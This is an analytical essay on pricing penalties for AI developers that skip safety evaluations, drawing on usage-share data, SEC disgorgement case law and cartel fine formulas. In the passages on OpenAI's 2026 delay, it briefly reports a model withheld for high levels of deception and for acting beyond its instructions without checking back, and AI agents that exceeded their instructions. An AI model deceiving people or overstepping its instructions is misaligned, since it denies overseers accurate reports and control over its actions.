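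Those customers often come from the developer's own older model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, took no visible usage from rivals and seems to have attracted new use. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and other events in the same weeks may have affected the results. But they suggest that a court would overstate the gain from an early release if it counted all of the new model's sales.

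Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to December 2025 and found rapid turnover. The ten most popular models that month had about 60% of usage on OpenRouter. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released.

The ranking of developers also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by the middle of it. In late August xAI took substantial share from both with a fast, cheap coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. Open-weight models together rose from about 25% of usage in January to 45% in August and were back at 25% by December. (The paper's introduction says their share stayed below 30%, which doesn't fit.)

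A developer can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. Anthropic remained programmers' favourite through several versions of Claude, until xAI's coding model arrived. A developer that wants to keep its lead this way has to release each new version early, so each one brings a temptation to skip an evaluation.

The market as a whole was far from winner-take-all. The largest developer usually had between 25% and 50% of usage, and the second largest between 15% and 30%. Individual uses were more concentrated. Translation was so concentrated that one developer must have had most of the usage. But a large share of one use may be worth little, since translation customers paid only about $0.17 per million input tokens, while customers for search engine optimisation paid $1.40.

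Even when customers stay, usage figures alone can't show how much of the demand comes from quality. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet customers used Claude more. Google was limiting access to Gemini at first, which explains some of the difference. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that the benchmark missed, or that customers may have stayed because of the brand or because their coding tools worked better with Claude.

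### Larger businesses

Businesses that buy directly from a large supplier seem less willing to switch models. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms using Microsoft's cloud service Azure. In mid-2023 more than 75% of these firms used only one model, and two years later slightly more than half still did. Most firms that used several models did over 90% of their work with one of them.

However, the Azure data make customers look more loyal than they are. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that changed models usually stayed with OpenAI. A firm that also bought Claude or Gemini elsewhere would still appear in the data as a customer with one model.

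*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, while Google's rose from 7% to 21%. The figures probably come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they warrant some caution.

OpenAI had the early lead in this market. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, its share started at 81%, almost exactly what the early firm keeps in the two-firm race, but fell to 40% in two years.

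Yet only 11% of business teams changed suppliers in the year before the 2025 figures, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. A developer could lose share even if few customers left, because the market was growing so fast. Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on APIs rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A developer that began with half of the market and kept all $1.75 billion of that spending, but won none of the new spending, would have ended up with a 21% share.

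For a profit-based penalty, the $1.75 billion matters more than the market share. If an early release brought in some of those customers, the developer may keep earning from them for years while its market share falls. A court that looked only at market share could conclude too soon that the developer had stopped profiting from its head start.

### Consumer chat

Neither OpenRouter nor Azure covers people who use ChatGPT or a rival app directly, and these people may behave differently. Few of them compare models on price and test scores. Habit and an assistant's memory of past conversations give them reasons to stay, and Google's long dominance of search shows that a consumer lead can last. But trying a rival app takes only a few minutes, and people can use another assistant without giving up ChatGPT.

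Revenue offers a hint, though only about OpenAI. According to a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), both individuals and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected in the autumn of 2026. Customers may have left for rivals, or fewer new customers may have started paying. A consumer lead may well last longer than a lead on OpenRouter, but the API evidence can't confirm it.

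### OpenAI's delay in 2026

OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra may be a limited test of what a company loses by delaying, because its customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

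The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. One of the newspaper's sources said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter.

The forecast must therefore have been about $62.5 billion, which is $12.5 billion a year more than OpenAI was earning, or about $1 billion a month. If the gap opened steadily over October and November, OpenAI had earned about $1 billion less than forecast by the end of November.

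This shortfall doesn't measure the effect of the delay. The newspaper's sources blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2, which might have disappointed customers whenever it came out. Anthropic was already ahead in coding and productivity tools. If the forecast was for the end of December, OpenAI was also less than 20% behind where it should have been in November.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. If rivals slowed down too, OpenAI lost less ground than it would have by delaying alone.

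The $1 billion is best treated as a loose upper limit on the revenue OpenAI lost to the delay by the end of November, assuming it would otherwise have met its forecast. The true figure could be close to zero, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout and releasing a deceptive model might have driven customers away. Two months of revenue is also too little to tell whether any customers who left in October will come back.

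### Could AI research make a lead permanent?

Most of the market evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and leads may last longer as AI does more of the research. Choi and colleagues describe an intelligence feedback loop, an idea they take from Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. A lab with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next generation faster, which extends its lead further, and it might eventually dominate the market.

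The loop is most worrying if the lab keeps its best models to itself. Rivals can study and imitate a model that is on sale, but not one that only the lab's own staff use. The lab could pay for its research by selling a weaker version, and stay ahead in secret.

Faster research alone does not lengthen a lead in time, however. Suppose one lab is three months behind another, and each lab's rate of progress depends only on how good its current model is. The trailing lab will reach every level of ability exactly three months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the gap in ability grows as progress speeds up. A three-month lead makes the leader's model about 19% better if ability doubles every year, and twice as good if it doubles every three months.

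The lead grows in months as well only if something else widens it. For example, the first lab might use its higher revenue to buy more chips, or investors might stop funding the second lab once its model is only half as good. Rising training costs make this plausible. The intelligence feedback loop could therefore make a lead permanent by cutting off a rival's money, even if the rival could have repeated all of the research.

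The lead has changed hands often so far. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the best benchmark scores for about a year. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, the top model changed more often, and each new one usually beat the last by a smaller margin. Most customers chose models well below the frontier, so a much better model might not win them over. But AI did a far smaller share of AI research then than it may do in future, so this record is only weak evidence against a permanent lead.

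It is also unclear how much skipping a safety evaluation would help a lab win such a lead. A lab can use a new model in its own research while still testing it for release, so the evaluation need not delay the intelligence feedback loop. Releasing early helps indirectly by bringing in money and user data. The incentive to skip the evaluation would be much stronger if the law required it before the lab's own staff could use the model.

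If skipping an evaluation secured a permanent lead, the gain could be a large part of the company's value. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to 박's summary. No fine a developer could pay would offset a gain of that size, so the authority would have to block the release.

### What a month's lead is worth

OpenAI's revenue allows a rough estimate of what a one-month lead is worth to a developer of its size. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $4.2 billion a month.

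Revenue growth can be used to estimate how much of that depends on releasing a month earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports growth of nearly 50% in one quarter, as demand picked up for recent models and business products. That is about 14% a month, so a firm running one month late would earn about 13% less at any given time. This is a high estimate, because it credits all of the growth to new models. If new models accounted for only a quarter of the growth, the firm would earn about 3% less.

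Suppose also that half of any extra revenue is left after paying for the computing power to serve the extra customers. This share is a guess, and the results are proportional to it.

| How long the extra revenue lasts | Profit if revenue is 3% higher | Profit if revenue is 13% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $60m | $270m |
| 4 months | $250m | $1.1bn |
| 24 months | $1.5bn | $6.5bn |

The one-month row is for the case where the extra customers leave as soon as a rival catches up. The four-month row roughly matches how long each leading developer stayed on top of OpenRouter in 2025, when three of them took turns in the lead. The two-year row matches about how long OpenAI's share of business spending took to fall by nearly half.

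The four-month row seems the most reasonable for API sales, and it gives a range of $250 million to $1.1 billion. Large businesses and consumers may stay longer, which would raise the figure. With a 25% chance of punishment, Becker's condition turns that range into a penalty of $1 billion to $4.3 billion. Across the whole table, the penalty ranges from about $250 million to $26 billion, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how long the revenue lasts.

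A developer can gain from an early release even while losing money. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If it would have lost $11.2 billion without an early release, the release gained it about $300 million. A law that takes only a firm's reported profit would collect none of that gain.

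The table also leaves out the effect on investors. If a month's lead raised OpenAI's valuation by 1%, its shareholders would gain $12.5 billion, nearly twice the highest figure in the table. An authority couldn't simply add this gain to the penalty, though, because a higher valuation partly reflects future profits that the table already includes.

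## Securities law: disgorgement and the Sripetch ruling

US courts have been estimating violators' gains for more than fifty years, often at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. Although the SEC doesn't regulate AI testing, an AI regulator that tried to take a developer's profits would probably face the same arguments in court, and one rule from the SEC's cases would help the regulator considerably.

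### How the SEC came to take profits

When Congress created the SEC in the 1930s, the agency could only ask a court to forbid future violations. Judges later added the power to take profits. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, insiders at a mining company had bought its shares before the public learned of a large ore discovery. A trial court ordered them to give up their profits in 1970, and an appeals court agreed in 1971. The SEC was soon asking for such orders routinely, although no statute expressly let a court grant them until 2021, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

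In 1989 a federal appeals court in Washington decided who should bear the risk when the size of a gain is uncertain. First City Financial, an investment company, had built up a stake of more than 5% in Ashland Oil, which the law required it to disclose within ten days. It disclosed late, and during the delay it bought more shares at prices that didn't yet reflect the news. The court held that the SEC had to show only a reasonable approximation of the profit connected to the violation. First City's actual profit on those shares, about $2.7 million, met that standard. First City then had to show clearly that the figure was wrong, because its violation had created the uncertainty.

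Courts still use this rule. In *SEC v. Spartan Securities Group* (2026), Island Capital Management made a false statement that helped get a shell company's shares into the electronic settlement system, without which they would have been hard to trade. The trial judge started from the fees in Island's own accounts and deducted the expenses that seemed legitimate. Island bore the risk of error for wider overheads it couldn't substantiate. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this approach, according to Casemine's *Exchange Act § 21(d)(7) Disgorgement May Be Ordered to the U.S. Treasury*. The case is a closer parallel to a skipped safety evaluation than most securities cases, because Island's violation got a product past a gatekeeper and onto the market.

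### Pricing an insider trader's gain

Suppose an executive learns that her company is about to accept a takeover offer. She buys 100,000 shares at $20, and the day after the announcement they trade at $30. If she had waited for the news to come out, as the law required, she would have paid $30, so her violation gained her $10 a share, or $1 million.

The court can use the market price to work out what would have happened without the violation. The price also shows where the profit from the violation ends. If the executive keeps her shares for a year and sells them at $36, the last $6 per share comes from holding a stock that anyone could have bought at $30. For this reason, a federal appeals court in *SEC v. MacDonald* (1983) limited disgorgement to the profit the insider had a reasonable time after the news came out.

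The court can also impose a civil penalty of up to three times the profit. The executive would then pay as much as $4 million, or four times her gain, plus interest. A payment of that size meets Becker's condition for deterring her if her chance of being punished is at least 25%. Interest matters because she may have had the use of the money for years before the court took it.

### Pricing the gain from a skipped test

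No market sells the same AI model in a tested and an untested version, so a regulator would have to construct the comparison itself. The First City rule would make this easier. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a three-month evaluation and gained $200 million. The regulator could present the developer's actual profit from the model during those three months. The developer would then have to show how much of that profit it would have earned anyway, for instance from customers who would have kept paying for an older model. The developer has the usage records and sales forecasts needed to show this, which the regulator may lack.

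The rule might also help when nobody knows what the skipped evaluation would have found. The regulator probably couldn't prove that the evaluation would have uncovered a fault that took a year to fix. But if the regulator can offer a year's profit as a reasonable approximation, the developer has to prove that the model would have passed sooner, and it has no test results because it chose not to run the test. A court would still want some reason to think a year was plausible, such as how long similar faults had taken to fix in other models.

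The cut-off in MacDonald could work against a regulator. Of the developer's $200 million, $135 million came from customers who stayed after its rivals had caught up. A court could reason that these customers were free to leave by then, and that the developer kept them on its own merits, much as the executive earned her last $6 by holding the stock. A developer's lawyers would surely make this argument, but the comparison is weak. Once the news was out, the executive had no advantage over other shareholders, while the developer still had customers it would not otherwise have won.

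Slow litigation has the advantage of leaving the court much less profit to forecast. The SEC sued in the Spartan case in 2019, and the appeals court ruled in 2026. After seven years, most of the profit from a lasting lead would already be in the developer's accounts. But a penalty seven years away does little to slow a race that may be over in two years.

### Net profits for victims

By the 2010s the SEC was often taking more than a defendant's profit and sending the money to the US Treasury. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement had become a penalty, so the SEC had only five years to bring a claim.

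*Liu v. SEC* (2020) limited the amount. A 2002 statute let the SEC seek "equitable relief", a term for remedies that English and American courts of equity traditionally granted. Those courts took wrongful profits but did not punish. The Supreme Court therefore held that the SEC could take no more than a defendant's net profit, after deducting legitimate expenses, and that the award had to be for victims. (The Federal Trade Commission lost its similar power altogether in 2021.)

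Six months after Liu, Congress expressly authorized the SEC to seek disgorgement of any "unjust enrichment" that a person received "as a result of" a violation. It also set deadlines of five or ten years, depending on the type of violation. It did not make clear whether the limits from Liu still applied.

Ongkaruck Sripetch, the next defendant to reach the Supreme Court, had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of them, he and his partners obtained shares, promoted them to the public and sold them once the price had risen. The trial court ordered him to pay about $2.5 million plus more than $1 million in interest, according to The D&O Diary (2026). Sripetch objected that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money. He argued that there were no victims without a loss, and that Liu allowed disgorgement only for victims.

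On June 4, 2026, all nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that courts had long taken wrongful profits from people who left their victims no poorer. In one of his examples, a man opened a cave to tourists, though about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't reach the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits.

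By the same reasoning, a court could order disgorgement for a skipped evaluation even if the untested model turned out to be harmless. Dividing the profit would be harder than in the cave case, where there was a boundary line to measure, because no such line separates the customers a model won by being early from those it won by being good.

### What Sripetch left open

Sripetch conceded that his schemes had violated his investors' legally protected interests, so the Court did not have to decide what counts as such an interest. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, point out that disgorgement may therefore be unavailable for technical violations, where a firm breaks a rule without violating any investor's rights. This is the most worrying gap for a regulator that wants to use disgorgement against AI developers, because a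 developer that skips a test and hurts nobody has arguably committed a technical violation. Its users got a model that worked, and although rivals that ran their tests lost sales, a court might not accept that the law was meant to protect those sales.

Courts also haven't settled whether the money has to go to victims. The SEC argues that the 2021 statute freed it from that requirement, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed in the Spartan case, where both sides accepted that paying investors was infeasible. In August 2026 the defendants asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeal, arguing that the SEC never identified any victims, as their lawyers announced in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Supreme Court* (2026). The answer also matters for ordinary insider trading, where victims normally can't be identified, as Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement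 Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) explains. The victims of a skipped AI evaluation would be at least as hard to identify.

The limit to net profits looks more likely to survive. The SEC conceded during the case that it could take only net profits causally connected to the violation, and the phrase "unjust enrichment" also suggests that limit. But Campbell and colleagues note that the Court didn't examine whether Congress had overridden the limit.

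Campbell and colleagues expect defendants and their experts to keep disputing how close that connection must be. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026), an opinion piece by a defence lawyer, advises other defence lawyers to do so, on the grounds that the true ceiling is lower than the SEC's opening demand suggests. An AI developer would have plenty of grounds for disputing the connection, since its sales depend on price, quality, brand and the timing of its own and its rivals' releases.

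Finally, a defendant facing disgorgement may have a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have this right when the SEC seeks penalties. In a separate opinion in *Sripetch*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the right should now extend to disgorgement, because Congress had listed disgorgement apart from equitable relief. The federal appeals courts are divided on the question. Gorsuch may be sympathetic to Thomas's view, since he co-wrote a 2016 memo suggesting that jury trials become the default in civil cases, as Baker and Erroll (2026) note in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*. In an AI case, a jury might have to decide how quickly engineers would have fixed a fault that nobody had looked for.

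Most of these difficulties come from presenting disgorgement as restitution rather than punishment. A legislature could avoid them by authorising a gain-based fine for skipping a required evaluation, payable to the Treasury whether or not there is a victim. The developer would probably be entitled to a jury if the agency sued it in a US federal court, but the fine could exceed the gain, which disgorgement can't.

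### Developers that lose money

The net-profit limit could be a serious problem in AI, because some leading developers have large revenue but no profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

Suppose OpenAI had released a model one month early by skipping an evaluation. The high estimate used earlier implies 13% more revenue for that month, or about $540 million at the end-of-November rate of about $4.2 billion a month. The net profit would depend on which costs the court deducted.

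| Costs deducted from the extra revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|
| None | $540m |
| Computing power for the extra customers (assumed to be half of revenue) | $270m |
| A proportional share of all OpenAI's costs (at the third-quarter rate of $2.09 per dollar earned) | −$590m |

Since Liu, a court can no longer use the first row, which ignores legitimate costs. The second row is the counterfactual gain, because OpenAI would have paid for its researchers, offices and training runs whether or not it skipped the evaluation. If the court uses the third row, OpenAI owes nothing.

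The $860 million difference between the last two rows comes entirely from accounting. In the Spartan case, Island lost the argument over overheads because it hadn't documented them. A large developer with a good accounting department could win that argument. An AI statute should specify that a firm may deduct only the costs that the violation caused.

Even then, some developers would owe very little. If serving the extra customers had cost $600 million instead of $270 million, the early release would have lost $60 million. A developer might accept that loss to win users and impress investors. A court could at least order the developer to pay what it saved by skipping the evaluation, since a saving can count as a gain. The Sripetch opinion cites a 1946 case in which a company used a man's egg-washing machine without his permission. Its profit was the labour it saved by not washing the eggs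 by hand. But an order to pay $5 million would hardly deter a developer that saved $5 million on an evaluation.

The rest of the gain would be in the value of the company. Courts in insider-trading cases do take gains in share value, but from traders who bought the shares. None of the rulings from Texas Gulf Sulphur to Sripetch takes a rise in a company's own value. Taking that rise would be awkward because it belongs to the shareholders, some of whom may have bought after the price went up. They would be paying for a gain that went to the people who sold to them.

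A court could more easily measure the developer's gain from raising money, because the shares are sold at an actual price. If an early release lifts the company's valuation by 1% and it then sells $10 billion of new shares, it issues about 1% fewer shares for the same money. That is worth roughly $100 million to the existing shareholders, far less than the $12.5 billion that a 1% rise would add to OpenAI's total value.

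Securities law already offers two partial precedents. When a company raises money by deceiving investors, courts can start from the amount it raised when calculating disgorgement. Liu was such a case, and in fiscal 2025 the SEC charged the founder of an AI company called Nate with raising more than $42 million through false statements (SEC, 2026). A developer that falsely told investors it tested every model could face a similar claim. But the claim would be based on the false statement, so a developer that said nothing about its testing might avoid one.

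The other precedent, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applies to people who hold the shares. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses and share-based pay they received, and any profit they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. A similar rule for skipped evaluations would miss most of the gain, since outside investors own most of a typical developer, but it would apply to the executives who decide when to release.

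### Sums ordered and collected

Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift in Priorities* (2026) lists the amounts the SEC obtained in orders over five fiscal years, each ending in September. *Financial Audit* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), contains the SEC's audited accounts, which show how much it collected in two of those years.

| Fiscal year | Disgorgement ordered | Penalties ordered | Total collected |
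|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4bn | $1.5bn | – |
| 2022 | $2.2bn | $4.2bn | – |
| 2023 | $3.4bn | $1.6bn | $2.8bn |
| 2024 | $6.1bn | $2.1bn | $1.7bn |
| 2025 | $10.8bn | $7.2bn | – |

The 2025 figures are misleading because $14.9 billion came from orders in a single case, which the SEC brought in 2009 over a Ponzi scheme run by Robert Allen Stanford. Excluding that case and sums already covered by other courts' orders, the SEC obtained $1.4 billion in disgorgement and $1.3 billion in penalties.

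GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) reports $4.8 billion in penalties collected in fiscal 2025. That is more than the adjusted total of new orders, so some of the money probably came from earlier cases or from orders the adjustment left out.

In 2024 the SEC collected about 21% as much money as was ordered that year, down from 58% in 2023. These percentages are rough, because the SEC may collect in one year what a court ordered in another, and its accounts leave out money that defendants pay directly to courts or receivers. Still, an agency that collects only 21% of a fine set at four times the gain takes less than the gain itself. An established AI developer would be easier to collect from than a collapsed Ponzi scheme, although one that is losing money might struggle to pay a multibillion-dollar fine if its investors stopped funding it.

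Little of the money reaches victims quickly. In 2024 the SEC collected $1.7 billion, including penalties, and returned $345 million, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Thomas complained that it had returned only that much after obtaining $6.1 billion in disgorgement orders, a ratio of about 18 to 1, but the $6.1 billion includes money the SEC never received. The SEC also sent $859 million to the Treasury and $257 million to a fund that pays whistleblowers, and at the end of the year it was holding $4.6 billion for investors.

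None of these figures measures deterrence. A large total could mean that the SEC is deterring violations or that many people are breaking the law. The number of insider-trading cases, where the threefold penalty applies, stayed between 28 and 43 a year from 2021 to 2025, while total enforcement actions rose from 697 to 784 and then fell to 456. The steady number of insider-trading cases may reflect how the SEC divides its staff more than how many people trade on inside information.

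The dispute that Sripetch settled might allow a better test of whether the threat of losing profits deters people. From 2023 until June 2026, the SEC had to prove investor losses to obtain disgorgement in the appeals court region that includes New York. Courts in the Boston region rejected that requirement in 2024. If the threat deters people, violations that cause no provable loss should have become relatively more common around New York. But such cases are rare, and a violator who expected a separate penalty anyway might not have noticed the difference.

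## Antitrust: cartels, delayed generic drugs and Google Search

The gain from an antitrust violation is harder to measure than the gain from insider trading, which a court can calculate from the share price. Antitrust authorities would have to estimate what the price or market share would have been without the violation. For cartels, groups of rivals that agree to keep prices up, they mostly use a formula instead of estimating the gain in each case. An AI regulator could copy parts of that approach. The US antitrust case over Google Search is the most prominent recent attempt to shrink a firm's lead directly.

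### The overcharge

The usual measure of a cartel's gain is the overcharge, the difference between the cartel's price and the price under competition. Suppose cement makers produce at €80 a tonne and would sell a million tonnes a year at €100 if they competed. They agree to charge €120 and sell 900,000 tonnes. Customers pay an overcharge of €20 a tonne, or €18 million a year. The cartel's gain is €2 million less, or €16 million, because it no longer earns €20 on each of the 100,000 tonnes it has stopped selling.

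Economists estimate the competitive price in two main ways. The first is to compare prices during the cartel with prices before or after it, allowing for changes in costs and demand. This is unreliable if a price war just before the cartel made the earlier price unusually low, or if the firms kept prices high afterwards without communicating. The second is to compare the cartel's prices with those in a similar market that had no cartel, such as cement in a neighbouring country. Economists then have to show that nothing else explains the difference.

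For a skipped AI evaluation, the comparison market would be a developer that released a similar model on schedule, but few developers are alike enough for that. A before-and-after comparison would also include the effect of the new model being better than the old one.

Even for cartels, the estimates vary widely. *Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande, 2019) found a median overcharge of 23% across 1,705 estimates for cartels from 1700 to 2018. The mean was much higher, at 49% in slightly older data, because a few cartels raised prices enormously. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni argued that such collections contain estimation errors and publication bias. Their corrected figures were a mean of 15.5% and a median of 16%, according to *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025).

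Some cartels gain very little from overcharging. In Connor and Lande's data, 93 of the overcharge estimates were zero. Compass Lexecon (2024), a consultancy whose economists testify in these cases, complains that courts tend to find small overcharges implausible because they assume nobody would risk a fine for so little.

### Fines by formula

Under US sentencing guidelines, a court setting a fine for price-fixing starts from 20% of the sales that the cartel affected, then multiplies that by a factor that depends on how blameworthy the firm was. The US Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Two* explains that the 20% rests on an assumption that price-fixing brings an average gain of 10% of the selling price and does more harm than that, because some customers stop buying. According to the commentary reproduced on Justia, the guidelines use a percentage to spare courts the time and expense of working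 out the actual gain or loss.

Prosecutors can still choose to prove the gain. The main US antitrust statute limits a company's fine to $100 million, but a general criminal statute allows up to twice the gross gain or loss. At the trial of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of LCD screens, a jury found in 2012 that the cartel had gained at least $500 million. That raised the maximum fine to $1 billion. Prosecutors requested the full amount, but the judge imposed $500 million. Because the jury's figure covered the whole cartel, prosecutors did not have to work out AU Optronics' share.

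The EU bases its fines on a firm's sales, without assuming how much the firm gained. According to the European Commission (2011), the EU's antitrust authority, the basic fine is up to 30% of a firm's yearly sales of the product, multiplied by the number of years the firm took part. Cartel members also pay an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, however short the cartel was. A turnover cap then limits the fine to 10% of the firm's yearly revenue from all its products.

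Suppose a firm sells €100 million of a product a year and spends five years in a cartel. The Commission sets both percentages at 16%, a typical choice.

- Sales and duration: 16% × €100 million × 5 = €80 million.
- Entry fee: 16% × €100 million = €16 million.
- Basic fine: €96 million.

If the cartel raised prices by 20%, then €16.7 million of each year's €100 million in sales was overcharge. Ignoring lost sales, the firm gained €83 million over the five years, so the fine exceeds the gain by €13 million. But if the firm's total revenue is only €600 million, the cap cuts the fine to €60 million, and the firm keeps €23 million of the gain. The cap reduced the fine for Solexis, a chemicals firm with a small turnover, from €31 million to €25.6 million, according to *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013). Firms that make little besides the cartel's product are the most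 likely to reach the cap.

Discounts cut the fine further. The first firm to confess with evidence pays no fine, later firms that confess can get up to 50% off, and a firm that settles gets another 10% off.

The entry fee matters most for short violations. A cartel that lasted one year would bring the same firm €16.7 million and cost it €32 million, nearly twice the gain. Skipping an AI evaluation is also a short violation, so a similar fee might suit it. Suppose a developer the size of OpenAI, with $50 billion in yearly revenue, releases a model one month early, and the model brings in half of that revenue. The cartel formula with the same percentages would give a fine of $4.3 billion, almost all of it from the entry fee. The 10% cap would be $5 billion. The earlier estimate of the penalty needed for a one-month lead was $1 billion to $4.3 billion, assuming a 25% chance of punishment and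 extra revenue that lasts four months.

The match is partly luck, and it depends on the developer having large sales. A start-up with $100 million in sales would pay about $17 million, even if releasing early had helped it raise billions from investors. The percentage also needs evidence behind it. Cartel authorities have more than a thousand overcharge estimates to support theirs, though these are disputed, while nobody has collected similar estimates of what developers gain by skipping AI tests.

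### Do cartel fines exceed the gains?

Connor and Lande think that cartels in the US are still profitable. For 75 cartels, they added up the fines, the private settlements and a notional $6 million for each year an executive spent in prison. They compared this total with the sanction needed to deter a cartel, which they calculated as the overcharge divided by the chance of being caught and convicted, estimated at 25% to 30%. The actual sanctions were between 9% and 21% of that level, depending on the overcharge figure. They recommend making sanctions five times as high. However, the cartels they studied date mostly from 1990 to 2005, and fines have risen since.

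In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier compared fines with cartels' estimated gains in 64 EU decisions from 1975 to 2009. They concluded that the fines were moderate regardless of the chance of detection. Allain and colleagues report that, by Combe and Monnier's benchmark, fines were high enough to deter in only one of the 64 decisions.

Allain and colleagues looked at 121 fines on individual firms from 2005 to 2010 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Depending on their assumptions, 30% to 80% of the fines were high enough to deter. The conclusions differ mainly because the two studies treat time differently. In Allain and colleagues' model, a cartel survives only if every member prefers to stay in it each year. Staying brings one more year's extra profit and one more year's risk of the fine. If the chance of detection is 15% a year, a fine of 6.7 times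 one year's gain is enough to make a member leave, however long the cartel has lasted. According to Allain and colleagues, Combe and Monnier instead divided the gain from all the years by the same 15%.

The firm in the example shows how much depends on this choice. Its fine is €96 million before the cap.

| Fine needed | Overcharge of 15% | Overcharge of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| To take the five-year gain and no more | €65m | €93m |
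| To deter: one year's gain ÷ 15% | €87m | €125m |
| To deter: five years' gain ÷ 56% | €117m | €168m |
| To deter: five years' gain ÷ 25% | €261m | €374m |
| To deter: five years' gain ÷ 15% | €435m | €623m |

The second row is Allain and colleagues' benchmark, the fourth uses Connor and Lande's lower detection figure, and the last uses the method attributed to Combe and Monnier. The 56% in the third row is the chance of being caught at some point in five years if the chance each year is 15%. The third row is more consistent than the last, which compares five years of gains with one year's risk of being caught. A regulator could describe the same €96 million fine as more than the firm's gain or as less than a sixth of the amount needed for deterrence.

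One weakness of Allain and colleagues' benchmark is its assumption that a firm that leaves the cartel also escapes punishment for the earlier years. If the authority can still find the old evidence, the firm has less reason to leave. The researchers also used fines from before leniency discounts where they could, so some firms paid much less than the figure tested.

For AI, it is better to base the penalty on the whole gain from a violation than on one year's gain. A cartel member decides each year whether to continue, but a developer that has released an untested model can't go back and test it first. The model may earn money for years from that one decision, so the penalty should be at least the gain over all those years divided by the chance that the violation is ever punished.

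All these calculations use detection rates that are close to guesses. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* points out that no reliable estimate exists, because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden. The 15% is the chance of being caught in a given year, estimated from cartels that authorities eventually caught, so it is little guide to the ones that got away. A regulator of AI evaluations would have the same problem, but could reduce it by requiring every developer to file its test results before release, since a missing file is easier to notice than a secret meeting.

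There is some evidence that firms respond to higher fines. Haucap and colleagues used a database of about 1,300 cases to compare cartels in the EU with cartels elsewhere, before and after the European Commission adopted its current formula for fines in 2006. The change seems to have reduced overcharges in the EU. But the database contains only discovered cartels, so it can't show whether fewer firms formed cartels.

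The basis for a fine also affects behaviour. In *How the design of cartel fines affects prices*, Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025) had 279 people play sellers who could form cartels and risk a fine. Fines depended on revenue in one group, profit in another and the overcharge in a third, with the same expected fine in each. Prices were highest with revenue-based fines, where cartels charged more than a monopolist would. A fine on revenue works like a tax on each sale, so a cartel sells less at a higher price. Prices were lowest when the fine rose with the overcharge. The players formed cartels equally often in all three groups.

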